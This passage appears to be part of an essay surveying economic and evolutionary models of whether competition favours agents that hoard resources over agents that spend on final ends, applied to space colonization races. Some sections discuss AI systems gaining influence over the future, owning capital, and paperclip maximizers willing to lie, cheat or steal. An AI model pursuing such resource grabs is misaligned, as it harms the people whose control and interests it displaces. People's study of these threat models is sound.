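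Consumption is part of what selection rewards here. Suppose a family with capital k produces √k a year, and a tenth of its capital wears out annually. If it saves half its output, its capital settles at 25 and its output at 5, leaving 2.5 a year to live on. If it saves 90%, its capital settles at 81 and its output at 9, leaving only 0.9. If it saves everything, it has the most capital, 100, but starves. Food that raises the next generation of workers brings in more resources, so it doesn't count as spending on a final end. The example fits the argument against spenders only if we separate what people need to work and have children from what they merely enjoy.

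Collins (2013) explains in *Natural selection and saving* that if each generation gets the same weight regardless of its size, each person gets less weight as the population grows, so the implied discount rate equals the rate of population growth. Hansson and Stuart used European population figures since 1500 to estimate this rate at between zero and a few per cent a year. But people in rich Western countries save much less than the golden rule requires. Either selection has not had time to produce the predicted preferences, or something else also matters, such as risks that a whole population shares.

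Hanson (1998), in *The Great Filter*, cited Hansson and Stuart to support his view that competition among space colonists should favour the fastest growth possible. His conclusion may be right, but it goes beyond their result. The population in their model has already filled its environment, whereas his colonists are spreading through an empty one. Their result also concerns saving at the golden-rule rate, which is not the same as growing as fast as possible.

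### Which investors survive in markets

Selection can happen in financial markets without births or deaths, because trade moves wealth from some investors to others. In the 1950s, Milton Friedman and other economists argued that competition weeds out firms that don't maximize profits. Blume and Easley survey later attempts to prove similar claims about investors, including their own 1992 and 2006 papers and a 2000 paper by Alvaro Sandroni.

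The 1992 paper compares rules for saving and betting, whatever the reason for following them. The investor whose share of total wealth has the highest expected growth rate (on a logarithmic scale) eventually owns everything. To achieve this, an investor saves at least as large a share of their wealth as anyone else does and divides those savings among bets in proportion to the true probabilities, which is the market counterpart of Kelly's rule. In his 1997 message on evolved preferences, Hanson concluded that the future would belong to very patient investors with a moderate aversion to risk. These investors still spend a little, so they would lose to someone who bet equally well and spent nothing.

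Sandroni's paper and the 2006 paper study investors who plan rationally but may hold false beliefs. Sandroni considers an economy whose assets yield dividends as trees yield fruit, and finds that among equally patient investors only those with correct expectations survive. Blume and Easley obtain a more general result for a finite number of investors who live forever, can bet on every possible event, and share total resources that stay within fixed limits. Each investor has a survival index,

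ln β − I

where I measures how far the investor's beliefs are from the true probabilities. Anyone whose index is below the highest eventually has almost nothing to consume.

Patience can make up for mistaken beliefs. Suppose two investors bet on a fair coin. One knows it is fair and has a discount factor of 0.95, so the index is −0.051. The other thinks it lands heads 60% of the time, which makes I about 0.020, but has a discount factor of 0.98, so the index is −0.041. The mistaken investor has the higher index and so eventually owns nearly all the wealth.

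This index doesn't depend on how quickly the value of extra spending falls, which seems to contradict the calculations with a 5% return. The difference is that total resources aren't growing here. An agent whose returns diminish quickly spends early because it expects to be richer later, but agents can't all become richer if total resources don't grow. Blume and Easley show that when the economy grows, the index gains a term that favours agents whose returns diminish slowly. Suppose total resources grow by 2% a year. An agent that discounts the future by 1% a year and values spending c at ln c will outlast an agent that discounts by only 0.1% a year but values it at −1/c. In a race to settle an empty universe, resources grow for a very long time, so how quickly an agent's returns diminish could matter more than its patience. It would matter much less once the universe was full.

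If investors can't bet on every event, a false belief can even help. In one of Blume and Easley's examples, two investors have the same discount factor and the same attitude to risk. An asset doubles in value each period, but one investor wrongly believes that it triples. By the saving formula above, the investor with correct beliefs saves 25% of her wealth each period and the optimist saves 37.5% of his. After ten periods she has less than 2% of their combined wealth. If they had valued spending c at −1/c, the optimist would have saved less than she did because he expected to be richer, and his share of the wealth would have shrunk instead.

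Blume and Easley also report a result about firms by Prajit Dutta and Roy Radner. A firm that tries to pay its owners as much as possible over time, giving less weight to later payments, will almost certainly go bankrupt eventually, while firms that follow some other policies have a chance of lasting forever. This is perhaps the closest economic parallel to the argument against spenders, because the owners want the firm for its dividends, and paying them out leaves the firm with less to survive on.

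These theorems all concern the very long run, and selection may be slow. With logarithmic values, the wealth of the investor who knew that the coin was fair would halve relative to her rival's only about every 65 years. Yan (2008), in *Natural Selection in Financial Markets*, finds that when investors differ only in their beliefs, markets remove the mistaken investors "excessively" slowly. If their preferences also differ, even slightly, an investor with badly wrong beliefs can come to dominate. Easley and Yang similarly find that investors who especially dislike losses can survive if people differ in patience or in how evenly they want to spread their spending over time.

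### Saving when machines do the work

Fortunes have not concentrated as these models suggest they might, partly because capital has needed workers. A third hammer is of little use to someone with two hands, so when the rich accumulate more capital, their returns fall and wages rise. Trammell and Patel (2025), in *Capital in the 22nd Century*, argue that this correction would fail if AI and robots could do all the work. Extra capital would then need no extra workers, and almost all income would come from owning capital. If some people persistently saved more than others, their incomes would pull further and further ahead.

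They expect nearly everything to end up with those who start out richest, save the most, take the right amount of risk, and can commit themselves and their heirs to keep saving and taking risks this way. Today, someone who wastes an inheritance can still earn a living, and a poor family can become rich by working or founding a company. If neither work nor enterprise paid, a family that spent its fortune could never rebuild it.

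Albrecht stresses in *Will AI Prove Piketty Right?* that the outcome depends on how easily firms can replace labour with capital. Most estimates put this well below the level at which capital's share of income would keep rising. Trammell and Patel accept that this was true in the past, so the dispute is about how completely machines will replace people. A commenter on Trammell and Patel's essay objects instead that AI systems may come to own the capital themselves. That would change who was competing, but saving would still be an advantage.

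Trammell and Patel note that American law makes charitable foundations spend about 5% of their assets a year, and they think this requirement would hardly matter if returns were many times higher. Higher returns would help a foundation grow despite the requirement, but wouldn't help it keep up with a non-spender who earned the same returns. If both started with the same wealth, the foundation would have only 0.6% as much as the non-spender after a century. Trammell and Patel also suggest that a government could stop heavy savers from outgrowing everyone else by requiring individuals to spend a minimum share of their wealth. If that minimum were more than anyone would otherwise spend, the Locusts would have to spend the same share as the Eudaimonians.

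## The reply that patient agents can spend later

Unlike charitable foundations, which spend because the law requires it, the Eudaimonians can defer all their spending until the race is over, so they lose no resources to it during the race. But their probes have to carry instructions for what to do afterwards, and Shulman estimated how much these instructions would slow the probes down.

### What it costs to carry a purpose

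Shulman assumed that both civilizations would use self-replicating probes. A probe lands near a star, builds more probes and fuel from what it finds there, and sends them on, first from star to star and then from galaxy to galaxy. To do this it needs an AI system, star maps and a technical library, which together might take up many exabytes (an exabyte is a billion gigabytes). Instructions to eventually start creating happy lives might add one part in a billion, which is at least a gigabyte, or enough for about a thousand long books. The instructions could also be very short, such as a command to obey later orders that follow behind the frontier.

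The engines, shielding and factories could weigh orders of magnitude more than the data, so Shulman put the loss of speed at perhaps a trillionth. While the Locusts travel 10 billion light-years, the Eudaimonians travel 9,999,999,999.99. Light would cross the gap of 0.01 light-years in less than four days. Chance events, such as meteorite strikes or an unlucky spacing of stars, would matter far more.

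These figures are guesses, and the result depends on them more than such a small gap suggests. Suppose the two civilizations start 10 light-years apart, each star goes to whoever reaches it first, and probes can fly straight through each other's territory. If space were not expanding, the slower side would end up with a ball of space around its home with a radius of about d/(2ε), where d is the distance between the two homes and ε is the slower side's handicap. The table shows what the slower side would get if both could settle everything within 10 billion light-years.

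| Handicap | Lag after 10 billion light-years | Radius of the slower side's ball | Slower side's share |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 in a trillion | 0.01 light-years | 5 trillion light-years | almost exactly half |
| 1 in a billion | 10 light-years | 5 billion light-years | about an eighth |
| 1 in a million | 10,000 light-years | 5 million light-years | about one part in 8 billion |

A handicap starts to matter when the lag it causes is about as large as the distance between the two homes. Civilizations that started 100 million light-years apart could bear a handicap ten million times larger with much the same result. Close neighbours could also bear a larger handicap, to some extent, if the slower side could stop its rival from crossing its territory, because the rival would then have to go around it.

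The argument also works only if the reachable universe is finite. Because space is expanding, galaxies recede from us faster the further away they are, so probes could only ever reach those within a few billion light-years. Shulman accepted that if unclaimed resources went on forever in every direction, any handicap would be too much. Even if the handicap were a trillionth, the slower side would be left with a fixed ball of space while the faster side's territory grew forever, so the slower side's share would fall towards zero.

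A finite universe also gives the Eudaimonians a reason to stop racing. Early on, arriving slightly sooner can win a star and every later colony founded from it, so they would put resources into speed much as the Locusts do. As the universe fills up, fewer colonies are left to win. Settlers in the last reachable galaxy have nowhere to send a probe, so they lose nothing by using their resources to create happy lives at once.

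### When a colony should leave the race

Hanson accepted that the reply works for a civilization that controls much of the frontier at the start. The self-control he asked for may be easier to program into a probe than to find in a human. He also pointed to his discussion of when colonists should stop racing.

Hanson's *The Rapacious Hardscrapple Frontier* describes colonists who send "seeds" from one oasis (a star or other place rich in resources) to the next. Most colonies fall behind through bad luck, even if they use the fastest possible strategy. A colony slightly behind should take larger risks to catch up, since lineages that give up too easily leave few descendants near the frontier. A colony far behind has almost no chance of catching up. If such colonies cared only about reaching the frontier, they would use up their resources on increasingly unlikely attempts, leaving mostly failed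 seeds and abandoned colonies behind it.

But a lineage can divert a tiny fraction of the resources at these far-behind oases to settlers who stay put, and still remain competitive for a long time. The settlers can develop their oasis and then repopulate deserted ones nearby. Hanson assumes that conquering even a moderately developed oasis would take more resources than it would gain, although long-distance weapons might be able to destroy one. The first settlers to stay could therefore keep the oases they had settled.

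A lineage's final share of a region then depends on how much of the frontier it held when the frontier passed through and on how often it left settlers behind. Suppose Eudaimonians hold 10% of the frontier and leave settlers at half of their oases, while their rivals hold 90% and leave settlers at 1% of theirs. The Eudaimonians have settled 5% of all the oases and their rivals 0.9%. If both then spread into the empty oases at the same rate, the Eudaimonians get about 85% of the region.

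The Eudaimonians therefore don't have to wait for the universe to fill up, because each colony can start spending its resources once it is too far behind the frontier to affect it. Hanson thinks selection still works against leaving settlers behind, but only weakly, and he expects their behaviour to be somewhat arbitrary. Selection would allow happy lives behind the frontier without making them any more likely than other uses of the same resources. Hanson gives his whole set of assumptions at least a 5% chance of applying well to at least 5% of our descendants.

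### Patience and stolen strategies

Christiano argued in 2013 that natural selection favours patience rather than selfishness. If a rival is filling the universe with copies of himself, someone who wants to fill it with happy people will gather resources too, or work with others to stop him, before she starts making people happy. Patience can also be an advantage outside markets. People who care about future generations may have more children, and people who care how their country will be governed in a century can use their influence on that instead of on today's arguments.

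He gave two reasons why evolution has not looked like this so far. First, animals rarely plan backwards from a distant goal, so evolution had to give them direct desires for the things that helped them multiply. Second, parents cannot reliably copy their values into their children, and a foundation cannot reliably copy its founder's values into new staff.

A Locust can be as patient as a Eudaimonian, so selection for patience does not favour one over the other. Even an agent that cares equally about every year will spend early if its returns diminish quickly within each year. More exactly, selection favours agents that spend little during the race, whatever their reason.

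In *The strategy-stealing assumption*, Christiano (writing as paulfchristiano, 2019) later applied this idea to competition between people and AI systems with other aims. The term comes from a proof about games like noughts and crosses, where an extra move never hurts. Suppose the second player had a strategy that always won. The first player could make any move and then follow that strategy as if she were the second player. Both players would then be certain to win, which is impossible, so the second player has no such strategy. Christiano's looser assumption is that any strategy an AI system might use to gain influence over the distant future would work about as well for people who have similar resources and AI systems that serve them.

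Copying a rival's strategy preserves an agent's share but does not increase it, so a group that starts with 1% of all resources and copies perfectly will still have 1% at the end. Christiano also allowed that people who care less about the distant future might lose some influence over it at the start, but only once. Someone who spends half her fortune at once and nothing afterwards will always have half as much as someone who spends nothing and earns the same returns, whereas someone who loses a fraction of her fortune every year keeps falling further behind.

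An agent also has to understand a strategy to copy it. In noughts and crosses both players can see every move, but a firm can keep its methods secret, and an AI system might use methods too subtle for people to follow. This makes copying harder for whichever side understands less, and it doesn't favour agents that want resources for their own sake.

In *The Grabby Values Selection Thesis*, Buhler (2023) calls the reply the "convergent preemptive colonization argument". He thinks selection will favour values that promote expansion, but that the reply gives good reason to doubt the effect is large. Still, he describes Shulman's version as "far from unassailable". In his view, much depends on which values are competing. The Eudaimonians may expand almost as fast as the Locusts, but agents who hate the thought of polluting space may not. Buhler expects much more selection among groups within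 a civilization than between civilizations, unless the civilization fixes its values early. One commenter on his essay suggests that if good engines let even mildly ambitious civilizations travel at nearly the speed of light, there would be little difference in speed for selection to act on.

### Whether the patient would also be good

Christiano also drew a more hopeful conclusion. He expected people's preferences about the distant future to turn out mostly moral, so that a future shaped by patient agents would probably be good. Crawford (2024), in *Should we expect the future to be good?*, divides this argument into three premises and disputes each. The premises are that people who care most about the distant future ("longtermists") will have the most influence over it, that these people's values are close to Christiano's, and that if both are true the future will be good.

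To examine the second premise, Crawford uses the replicator equation, a standard model of how the shares of competing groups change:

dxᵢ/dt = xᵢ(fᵢ − f̄)

Here xᵢ is a group's share of the population, fᵢ is the rate at which it spreads, and f̄ is the average rate. A group's share grows if it spreads faster than average. Crawford starts with 1% longtermists who share Christiano's values, 0.2% fanatics who also care about the distant future but want something terrible, and 98.8% people who care mainly about the near future. Their rates are 1.5, 1.8 and 1 respectively. The first group reaches about 20% of the population after eight or nine periods, but by then the fanatics are already about half of it. After twenty periods the first group is down to about 1%.

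Crawford doesn't think it likely that one fanatical group would always spread faster than Christiano's allies. He also gives an example in which the allies win even though some fanatical group is always growing faster than they are. Ten fanatical groups take turns growing at a rate of 2 and grow at 0.8 the rest of the time, so each averages only 0.92, while the allies stay at 1.5. The outcome depends on which group spreads fastest over the long run, and Crawford sees no principled way to put probabilities on this. Fanatics may recruit well in frightening times and seize power more ruthlessly, while their opponents may reason better and cooperate more easily.

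Crawford's objection to the first premise is that people who care about the distant future may be too cautious. They know their actions could have enormous consequences, and they may doubt both their predictions and their values, so they hesitate to act drastically. Someone with short-term aims may reshape institutions without worrying about the next thousand years. His objection to the third premise is that even if well-meaning longtermists had sole control, they might fail to give AI systems their values, or might succeed and later find they had chosen the wrong ones.

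The fanatics are evidence against Christiano's optimism but not against deferring spending, because they are patient too. In the model's notation, the reply is that two groups following the same policy have the same f, whatever they plan to do later, so neither gains on the other. Caution is more of a problem for the reply, because a civilization that takes a thousand years to decide whether to launch its probes falls behind one that launches immediately, even if neither spends anything.

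### When waiting pays

An agent has good reason to delay spending if it discounts the future only slightly, the value of extra spending falls slowly as it spends more, its holdings are secure, and it can tell when the race is over.

How patient an agent must be to keep saving depends on how fast its resources grow. At a 5% return, an agent that values benefits in proportion to spending will wait as long as it values a benefit next year at more than 1/1.05, or about 95%, of the same benefit now. Settling space requires much more patience because growth slows over time. A civilization that spreads in all directions at a constant speed holds a volume proportional to t³ after t years, so its yearly growth rate is about 3/t. This is 0.3% after a thousand years and three parts in a billion after a billion years. If such a civilization discounted the future by 0.1% a year and had to spend everything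 at once, it would do so about 3,000 years after setting out, when it had spread across only a small part of its own galaxy.

Danger has a similar effect. Suppose an agent that doesn't discount at all has a probability p each year of losing everything, through conquest, for example, or because its heirs come to want something else. If it waits a year, each unit becomes 1.05 units with probability 1 − p and nothing otherwise. Waiting therefore pays only if

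(1 − p) × 1.05 > 1

which means that p must be below 0.05/1.05, or about 4.8%. If the agent also values next year's benefits at 98% of this year's, the limit falls to about 2.8%.

A terminal accumulator has no such limit, because it has nothing to spend its resources on and so no reason to spend early, however great the danger. It may move its holdings somewhere safer or build better defences, but the Eudaimonians can do that too. If the remaining danger is 10% a year, the Eudaimonians should spend everything now, while the terminal accumulators should carry on, even though their expected holdings shrink by 5.5% a year. If the danger passes before the terminal accumulators are all ruined, they will own whatever is left. Selection can therefore favour them even if their holdings never grow, because the Eudaimonians had good reason to spend everything.

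Even when waiting raises expected holdings, almost every agent that waits can end up with nothing. With a 4% chance of losing everything each year, expected holdings grow by 0.8% a year and more than double in a century, but an agent that waits a century has only a 1.7% chance of having anything left. Such an agent is much like the gambler who stakes everything on each round, and the Eudaimonians could accept that risk only if many colonies faced it separately.

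The last condition is easier for civilizations to meet than for firms. Astronomers can work out which galaxies probes could still reach, and a colony can tell how far it is behind the frontier. A firm that hopes to treat its workers generously after beating its competitors has no comparable date for doing so, because new competitors can always appear.

### If waiting always pays

Now suppose the race has no end. An agent earns 5% a year, faces no danger, doesn't discount the future, and benefits in proportion to what it spends. If it spends everything after n years, it gets 1.05ⁿ times as much benefit as if it had spent everything at the start. Waiting one more year is always better, so no date is best. But if the agent always waits, it gets nothing, which is worse than spending on any date.

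The philosopher John Pollock published a puzzle of this form in 1983, and Futility Closet's *Alcohol Problem* (2013) reprints it. Ordinary wine improves for a while and then goes bad, but a bottle of EverBetter Wine "continues to get better forever". The puzzle is when its owner should drink it. The owner could choose a date from an infinite list or decide each evening whether to open the bottle. The Routledge Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Infinity in ethics* (2001) treats these as related puzzles, one with infinitely many options in a single choice and the other with a few options in each of infinitely many choices.

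In the first version, there is no best date to spend, because waiting another year always gets the agent 5% more. But it can still choose a good date. If it commits to spending everything after a thousand years, it will get about 1.5 billion trillion times as much as if it had spent everything immediately.

The second version is harder, because when the thousandth year arrives, the agent has the same reason to wait as it had in every earlier year. If it reconsiders each year and acts on that reason, it will never spend. It must either bind itself in advance or be willing to keep to its plan even when waiting one more year would do better. The Eudaimonians would therefore need self-control to stop waiting, whereas Hanson worried that they would lack the self-control to continue.

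Spending a little each year doesn't solve the problem either. Over an endless future, an agent that spends 2% of its wealth each year and one that spends 1% both get infinite total benefits. But from about year 95 onward, the agent that spends 1% has the larger running total. An agent that spends 0.5% eventually overtakes both, and so on for ever smaller shares, but an agent that spends nothing gets no benefits.

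Agents that want resources for their own sake needn't have this problem. An agent that values having resources, or values each year of growth, gets what it wants along the way. An agent that cares only about how much it will finally own does have a problem, because if the competition never ends, there is no final amount.

Suppose an agent values benefits in proportion to spending and faces a 4% chance each year of losing everything. Waiting still looks better every year, so the agent will almost certainly lose everything before it spends anything. But the risk can determine when the agent should spend if there is also a limit to how much good spending can do. Suppose that spending w units all at once is worth w/(w + 1,000), so that no amount is worth more than 1, and that the risk is 1% a year. An agent that starts with one unit should then wait about 169 years, until it has about 3,800 units.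 After that, another year's growth would add less value than the risk would take away.

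## Costs that final ends impose before any spending

An agent that waits until the right date to spend on its final end loses no resources to that end before then. But the end may still slow it down by limiting what it is willing to use up or do to win. The few extra instructions a probe must carry probably matter least. Reluctance to burn resources could matter much more, because an agent that hopes to use a galaxy later has a reason not to destroy it now.

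### Why a frontier rewards burning

Hanson (1998), in *Burning the Cosmic Commons*, worked out how colonists would behave after a very long race. He assumed that each oasis goes to whoever lands a seed there first, because nobody can enforce a claim to an empty one. He also assumed that colonists want different things, that each colony can act on its own wishes, and that the race lasts long enough for selection to determine who leads.

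The average number of a colony's seeds that survive the journey is

G = R/(C × A)

where R is the resources the colony has gathered by the time it launches, C is the cost of each seed, and A is the number of seeds it must launch for one to survive. If G is 1, the lineage just keeps up its numbers. If G were 2 at the front, the lineage could launch earlier or build faster seeds, give up half of its survivors, and pull ahead without shrinking. A lineage that kept G at 2 would therefore lose its lead to one that made this trade. The front ends up belonging to lineages that travel as fast as they can while keeping G at 1, so all the resources a colony gathers at an oasis produce, on average, one new colony.

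Suppose a colony has enough resources to build a trillion ordinary seeds, and only one survives. If dust and radiation destroy seeds at a constant rate per light-year, the colony would need only a million seeds destroyed at half that rate for one to survive. It could therefore use up to a million times as many resources to build each one.

Hanson compared hurried colonization to a wildfire that consumes the kindling and leaves the thick trunks mostly untouched. Colonists in a hurry take whatever gives quick growth and ignore slower projects, such as collecting most of a star's light. Slower settlers might therefore find plenty left. But a second wave moving at 79% of the first wave's speed would cover only about half as much space in the same time, since volume grows with the cube of distance.

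In Hanson's model, selection shapes how much colonists value having a seed land at a particular place and time, whether for its own sake or as a means to something else. Hanson found that they would be infinitely patient about any investment whose returns kept up with the wave, and the Eudaimonians could be that patient too. Colonists who fall behind keep chasing the frontier instead of building lasting civilizations, but only because Hanson assumed that they keep the preferences of their ancestors at the front. The model gives a reason to expect colonists to burn resources at a frontier, whatever they ultimately want.

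### When burning separates the two types

Carlsmith imagined locusts that arrive in a new galaxy and burn it to reach the next one 1% faster. If the next galaxy is 2.5 million light-years away and probes travel at half the speed of light, the journey takes 5 million years, and burning the first galaxy shortens it by about 50,000 years.

The Eudaimonians would burn the galaxy only if they expected the head start to bring in more than the galaxy itself could have provided. Let p be the probability that the head start decides who gets the next galaxy, and let n be the number of galaxies that the winner will eventually hold as a result, including that one. The Eudaimonians should burn a galaxy if

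p × n > 1

If p is 10% and n is 50, they give up one galaxy and gain five on average, so they should burn the galaxy. If n is only 3, they gain 0.3 of a galaxy on average, so they should keep it. The Locusts would burn it in both cases.

The two types therefore differ only when burning gains some speed but destroys more than it brings in. To see whether selection favours the Locusts in that case, suppose that each side will end up with 150 galaxies if neither burns any, and that one side can burn 10 of its own to win some that its rival would otherwise have settled.

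| Galaxies won by burning 10 | Would Eudaimonians do it? | Burner's total | Rival's total | Burner's share |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 12 | Yes | 152 | 138 | 52.4% |
| 8 | No | 148 | 142 | 51.0% |
| 3 | No | 143 | 147 | 49.3% |

In the middle row, the Locusts lose two galaxies overall while the Eudaimonians lose eight, so the Locusts' share rises. In general, burning galaxies raises a side's share if the number it wins divided by the number it burns is greater than its rival's share of the total. With equal sides, this gives the Locusts an advantage when they win between 5 and 10 galaxies for every 10 they burn. A side that started with 10% of the galaxies would have to win more than 9 for every 10 it burned.

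When the Locusts win only three galaxies, burning reduces their share, though they might still lead at the frontier. If that lead eventually brings in more than the burning destroyed, n should include those later gains, and Eudaimonians who plan that far ahead will burn too.

The terminal accumulator that gains most when its rivals spend cares about the total that it and its copies hold. Like the Eudaimonians, it would refuse to burn 10 galaxies to win 8. Only an agent that cares about speed, or about its share compared with its rival's, would accept, so burning also favours a different kind of terminal accumulator.

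### How long burning goes on paying

Shulman agreed that the Eudaimonians would burn resources early in the race, but he expected them to cut back well before the universe was full. How soon depends on how often a head start determines who gets a galaxy.

Suppose the reachable universe is a ball of evenly spaced galaxies with a radius of 1,000 hops, and each galaxy at the frontier leads, on average, to an equal share of everything beyond the frontier. The table shows the expected gain from using up one galaxy for a 1% chance of gaining another.

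| Hops from home | Galaxies already settled | Later galaxies per frontier galaxy | Expected gain, in galaxies |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 0.1% | 33,300 | 333 |
| 500 | 12.5% | 1,170 | 12 |
| 900 | 73% | 110 | 1.1 |
| 990 | 97% | 10 | 0.1 |

At these odds, burning would be worthwhile until settlers had reached about three quarters of all the galaxies. If the chance were 0.1%, it would stop being worthwhile once they had reached about 15%. One of Shulman's examples of wasteful burning is taking apart a solar system for a 1 in 10 trillion chance of reaching the frontier. If a galaxy has 100 billion stars, even that is worthwhile whenever success would bring in more than 100 galaxies. If the Eudaimonians burned as hard as the Locusts, they might keep their share of the universe but have far less of it left to fill with happy lives.

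Physics may limit the damage, because going from 99% to 99.9% of the speed of light takes about three and a half times as much energy and makes a probe less than 1% faster. Locusts that burned their first few galaxies for a quick start might also have too little left for the longer race. Sandberg (2018), in *Space races*, found that a civilization can do well by first expanding slowly nearby and then using the resources it gains to expand far away at high speed. He also found that when two groups of the same species race under transparency, the one with more resources completely pre-empts the other.

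### Objections to the means

An agent can also fall behind because it objects to something that would help it win. Buhler compared two groups of agents that value happiness, one that also objects to suffering and one that objects to nothing. He used the term "disvalue penalty" for the harm, by its own standards, that an agent would have to cause to create as much value as it could. If the fastest expansion causes three units of suffering for every ten of happiness, the first group has a penalty of 3/10 and the second has none.

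Suppose two groups can each choose between a fast route that would create 100 units of happiness and 30 of suffering, and a slower one that would create 90 units of happiness and 5 of suffering. The first group subtracts suffering from happiness, which gives 70 for the fast route and 85 for the slow one, so it takes the slow route. The second group counts only happiness, so it takes the fast route. The first group falls behind before either has spent anything on its final end.

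Buhler argued that a civilization that wants to prevent suffering cannot leave all of that work until after the race to settle space. If it wants to avoid terrible wars, it has to plan for them before it meets its rivals. If the programs that run the expansion can suffer, they will suffer during the race. Buhler also thought that people who care a great deal about suffering tend to doubt that settling space is a good idea, and may mind causing suffering more than failing to prevent it. They could join the faster group and argue for caution, but he expected the group to gradually push out anyone who slowed it down. He was deeply uncertain how large the overall effect would be.

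The loss from suffering during the colonization race may be small for agents willing to weigh suffering against happiness. Shulman pointed out that probes would have little room for computers. Suppose that the suffering during the race is a millionth of the happiness that the colonies will create. A civilization that gives suffering a thousand times the weight of happiness would still lose only 0.1% of the value it hopes for, but one that refuses to cause any suffering would have to forgo colonization.

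Carlsmith gave other examples of how copying a rival's strategy might fail. Agents with good values might refuse to lie, cheat or steal, though a paperclip maximizer would not. The most competitive political system might be a tyranny, although the success of freer societies over the past century is limited evidence against this. It may be easier to persuade people of some values than of others. Good agents may have to protect frail biological humans, or may stop to check whether they are making a mistake while less cautious agents go ahead.

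These handicaps would affect a long competition in different ways. An agent with a rule against stealing gives something up each time it could have gained by theft, although it may recover some of this if others trust it more. Protecting one inhabited planet takes a negligible share of the resources of a thousand galaxies, but an enemy that can threaten the planet may be able to demand far more than its upkeep.

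A delay for reflection happens only once, and its effect depends on how far away a rival is. Suppose a civilization thinks for a thousand years before launching probes that travel at nearly the speed of light. If a rival 10 light-years away launches at once, its probes will arrive long before the thousand years are up. If the rival is 100 million light-years away, the delay moves the border between them by only about 500 light-years, when each would otherwise have advanced 50 million.

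Wanting resources as a means does not in itself create any of these handicaps. A paperclip maximizer wants resources only as a means, yet it has no moral rules or human dependants. A family that loves money for its own sake may still refuse to steal. When an audience member raised a similar point, Carlsmith admitted that his comparison was a bit of a cheat, since he could pick the most threatening rival from all possible value systems. He saw some hope in this, because the process that produces real competitors may never produce that rival.

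### Rivals that would stop and rivals that would not

Carlsmith distinguished between races that every participant would prefer to end and races against an agent that wants to race for its own sake. Suppose again that burning 10 galaxies wins 12 from the other side. Each side does better by burning, whatever the other does. But if both burn, their gains cancel, and each ends up with 140 galaxies instead of 150.

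If one side wants happy lives and the other wants paperclips, both would prefer an agreement not to burn resources. Each would need a way to check that the other was keeping it, and Carlsmith was hopeful that better technology would help. Competition among many separate colonizers would make such an agreement harder. *Relativistic Colonization* argues that their individual incentives would lead them to burn much of the cosmos as rocket fuel. One commenter there concluded that we should try to avoid developing powerful space technology before a single authority exists to control its use.

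Carlsmith thought that locusts would refuse any such agreement, because they like burning resources. They would also refuse to end an arms race, because they like building weapons. But some agents that want resources for their own sake would readily agree. A miser, for example, would be delighted to keep its 10 galaxies.

Even an expander might accept a trade if it cares about how much new territory it reaches and not about speed itself. Suppose it could burn 10 old galaxies to win 8 new ones. The Eudaimonians could let it have the 8 in exchange for the 10. The expander would reach as much new territory as it would have by burning, and the Eudaimonians would end up with 152 galaxies instead of 142. Deals are easier to make when the two sides want different galaxies.

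Carlsmith saw no remedy for agents that want speed or consumption for its own sake except to stop anyone from creating them or to keep them from becoming powerful. He found this frightening too, because it could require extensive control over what everyone else does. Such control might become tyrannical or end growth and discovery.

### If defence has the advantage

A commenter on Carlsmith's talk thought such measures might be less necessary because defence probably has the advantage in space. Whoever reaches resources first could then keep them from others with little effort, since attackers have to cross enormous distances to reach defenders who are already there. The commenter put the probability that defence has this advantage at perhaps 80%, and so expected that leaving locusts entirely unchecked would lose about 20% of the value of the future.

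In a 2026 video based on an analysis by Beren Millidge, Wiblin similarly concluded that known physics strongly favours defence in wars between galaxies. The Andromeda galaxy is about 2.5 million light-years away, so an attacker there would see us as we were 2.5 million years ago, and its laser beam would take another 2.5 million years to arrive. The beam could hit a star, whose path is predictable, but would probably miss a habitat that kept changing course at random. A projectile could steer towards the habitat, but defenders might see it coming and would only have to nudge it aside.

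Distance gives less protection within a galaxy than between galaxies, because the delays are much shorter. Defence might also rule out the most efficient structures if these are too large to dodge attacks. Carlsmith was surprised at how confidently people told him that defence wins in space. A commenter on Buhler's argument suggested that agents who hate suffering might deliberately trigger vacuum decay, a collapse of empty space into a different state that would destroy everything it reached. This would stop the winners of the race from enjoying their victory. The commenter thought there was about a 40% chance that agents in our universe could cause such a collapse.

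The 20% estimate assumes that locusts take everything if attack has the advantage and nothing if defence does. The second assumption is doubtful, because defence helps a civilization keep a galaxy but doesn't determine who gets there first. In Hanson's frontier model, the fastest colonists take the frontier even though nobody conquers anyone. If whoever arrives first can keep a galaxy forever, arriving first is worth more, and both sides have more reason to use up resources in the race.

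Suppose locusts get a share b of the galaxies when defence has the advantage, and all of them when it does not. If defence has an 80% chance of having the advantage, the expected loss is 0.2 + 0.8b. The table gives the loss for other probabilities.

| Locusts' share if defence has the advantage | Loss if defence is 50% likely to have it | Loss if 80% likely | Loss if 95% likely |
|---|---|---|---|
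| None | 50% | 20% | 5% |
| 10% | 55% | 28% | 15% |
| 50% | 75% | 60% | 53% |

The probability that defence has the advantage matters a great deal if locusts are rare or start late, and much less if they start on equal terms with everyone else. Raising it from 80% to 95% removes three quarters of the loss if locusts would settle nothing, but only about an eighth if they would settle half of the galaxies.

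The other assumption may be too pessimistic. If attack has the advantage, the Eudaimonians can attack too. If they kept half of the galaxies on average, the commenter's estimate would fall from 20% to 10%. But locusts might fight wars that other agents would avoid. A paperclip maximizer would not use up 10 galaxies to conquer 8, because that would leave it with fewer paperclips. A locust that enjoys using up galaxies might attack anyway, so an advantage for defence would deter it less reliably.

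## When both types behave alike, and what selection then does

Selection can favour one type of agent over another only if the two do different things, or do the same things using different amounts of resources. Suppose two bakers both get up at four every morning, one because she loves baking and the other because he is saving for a boat. If their bread is equally good and sells at the same price, competition between bakeries will favour neither motive. Agents with different values are observationally equivalent if they make the same choices in every situation considered. The bakers are equivalent only while the second is still saving, because once he can afford the boat he no longer has that reason to bake.

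The two types of agent behave differently if only one of them is willing to burn galaxies or has a rule against stealing. Without such a difference, an agent can care a good deal about resources for their own sake and still act as if it did not.

### Enjoying gains and disliking losses

In reinforcement learning, a branch of AI, a program learns from numerical rewards which actions to take. Trainers often add extra rewards to guide it, and they need to know when these will change what it ends up doing. Ng, Harada and Russell (1999), in *Policy Invariance Under Reward Transformations*, considered an agent that moves from state to state, collects a reward at each step, and discounts each later step by a factor γ. They proved that an extra reward leaves the best policy unchanged if it has the form

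F = γΦ(next state) − Φ(present state)

Here Φ, the "potential", can be any number that depends only on the state. Let it be the resources that the agent holds. Over T steps, the discounted extra rewards add up to

(γΦ₁ − Φ₀) + γ(γΦ₂ − Φ₁) + … = γᵀΦ_T − Φ₀

The intermediate terms cancel. If the first term on the right goes to zero, the total is −Φ₀ whatever the agent does. Every plan's value then changes by the same amount, so the best plan stays the same.

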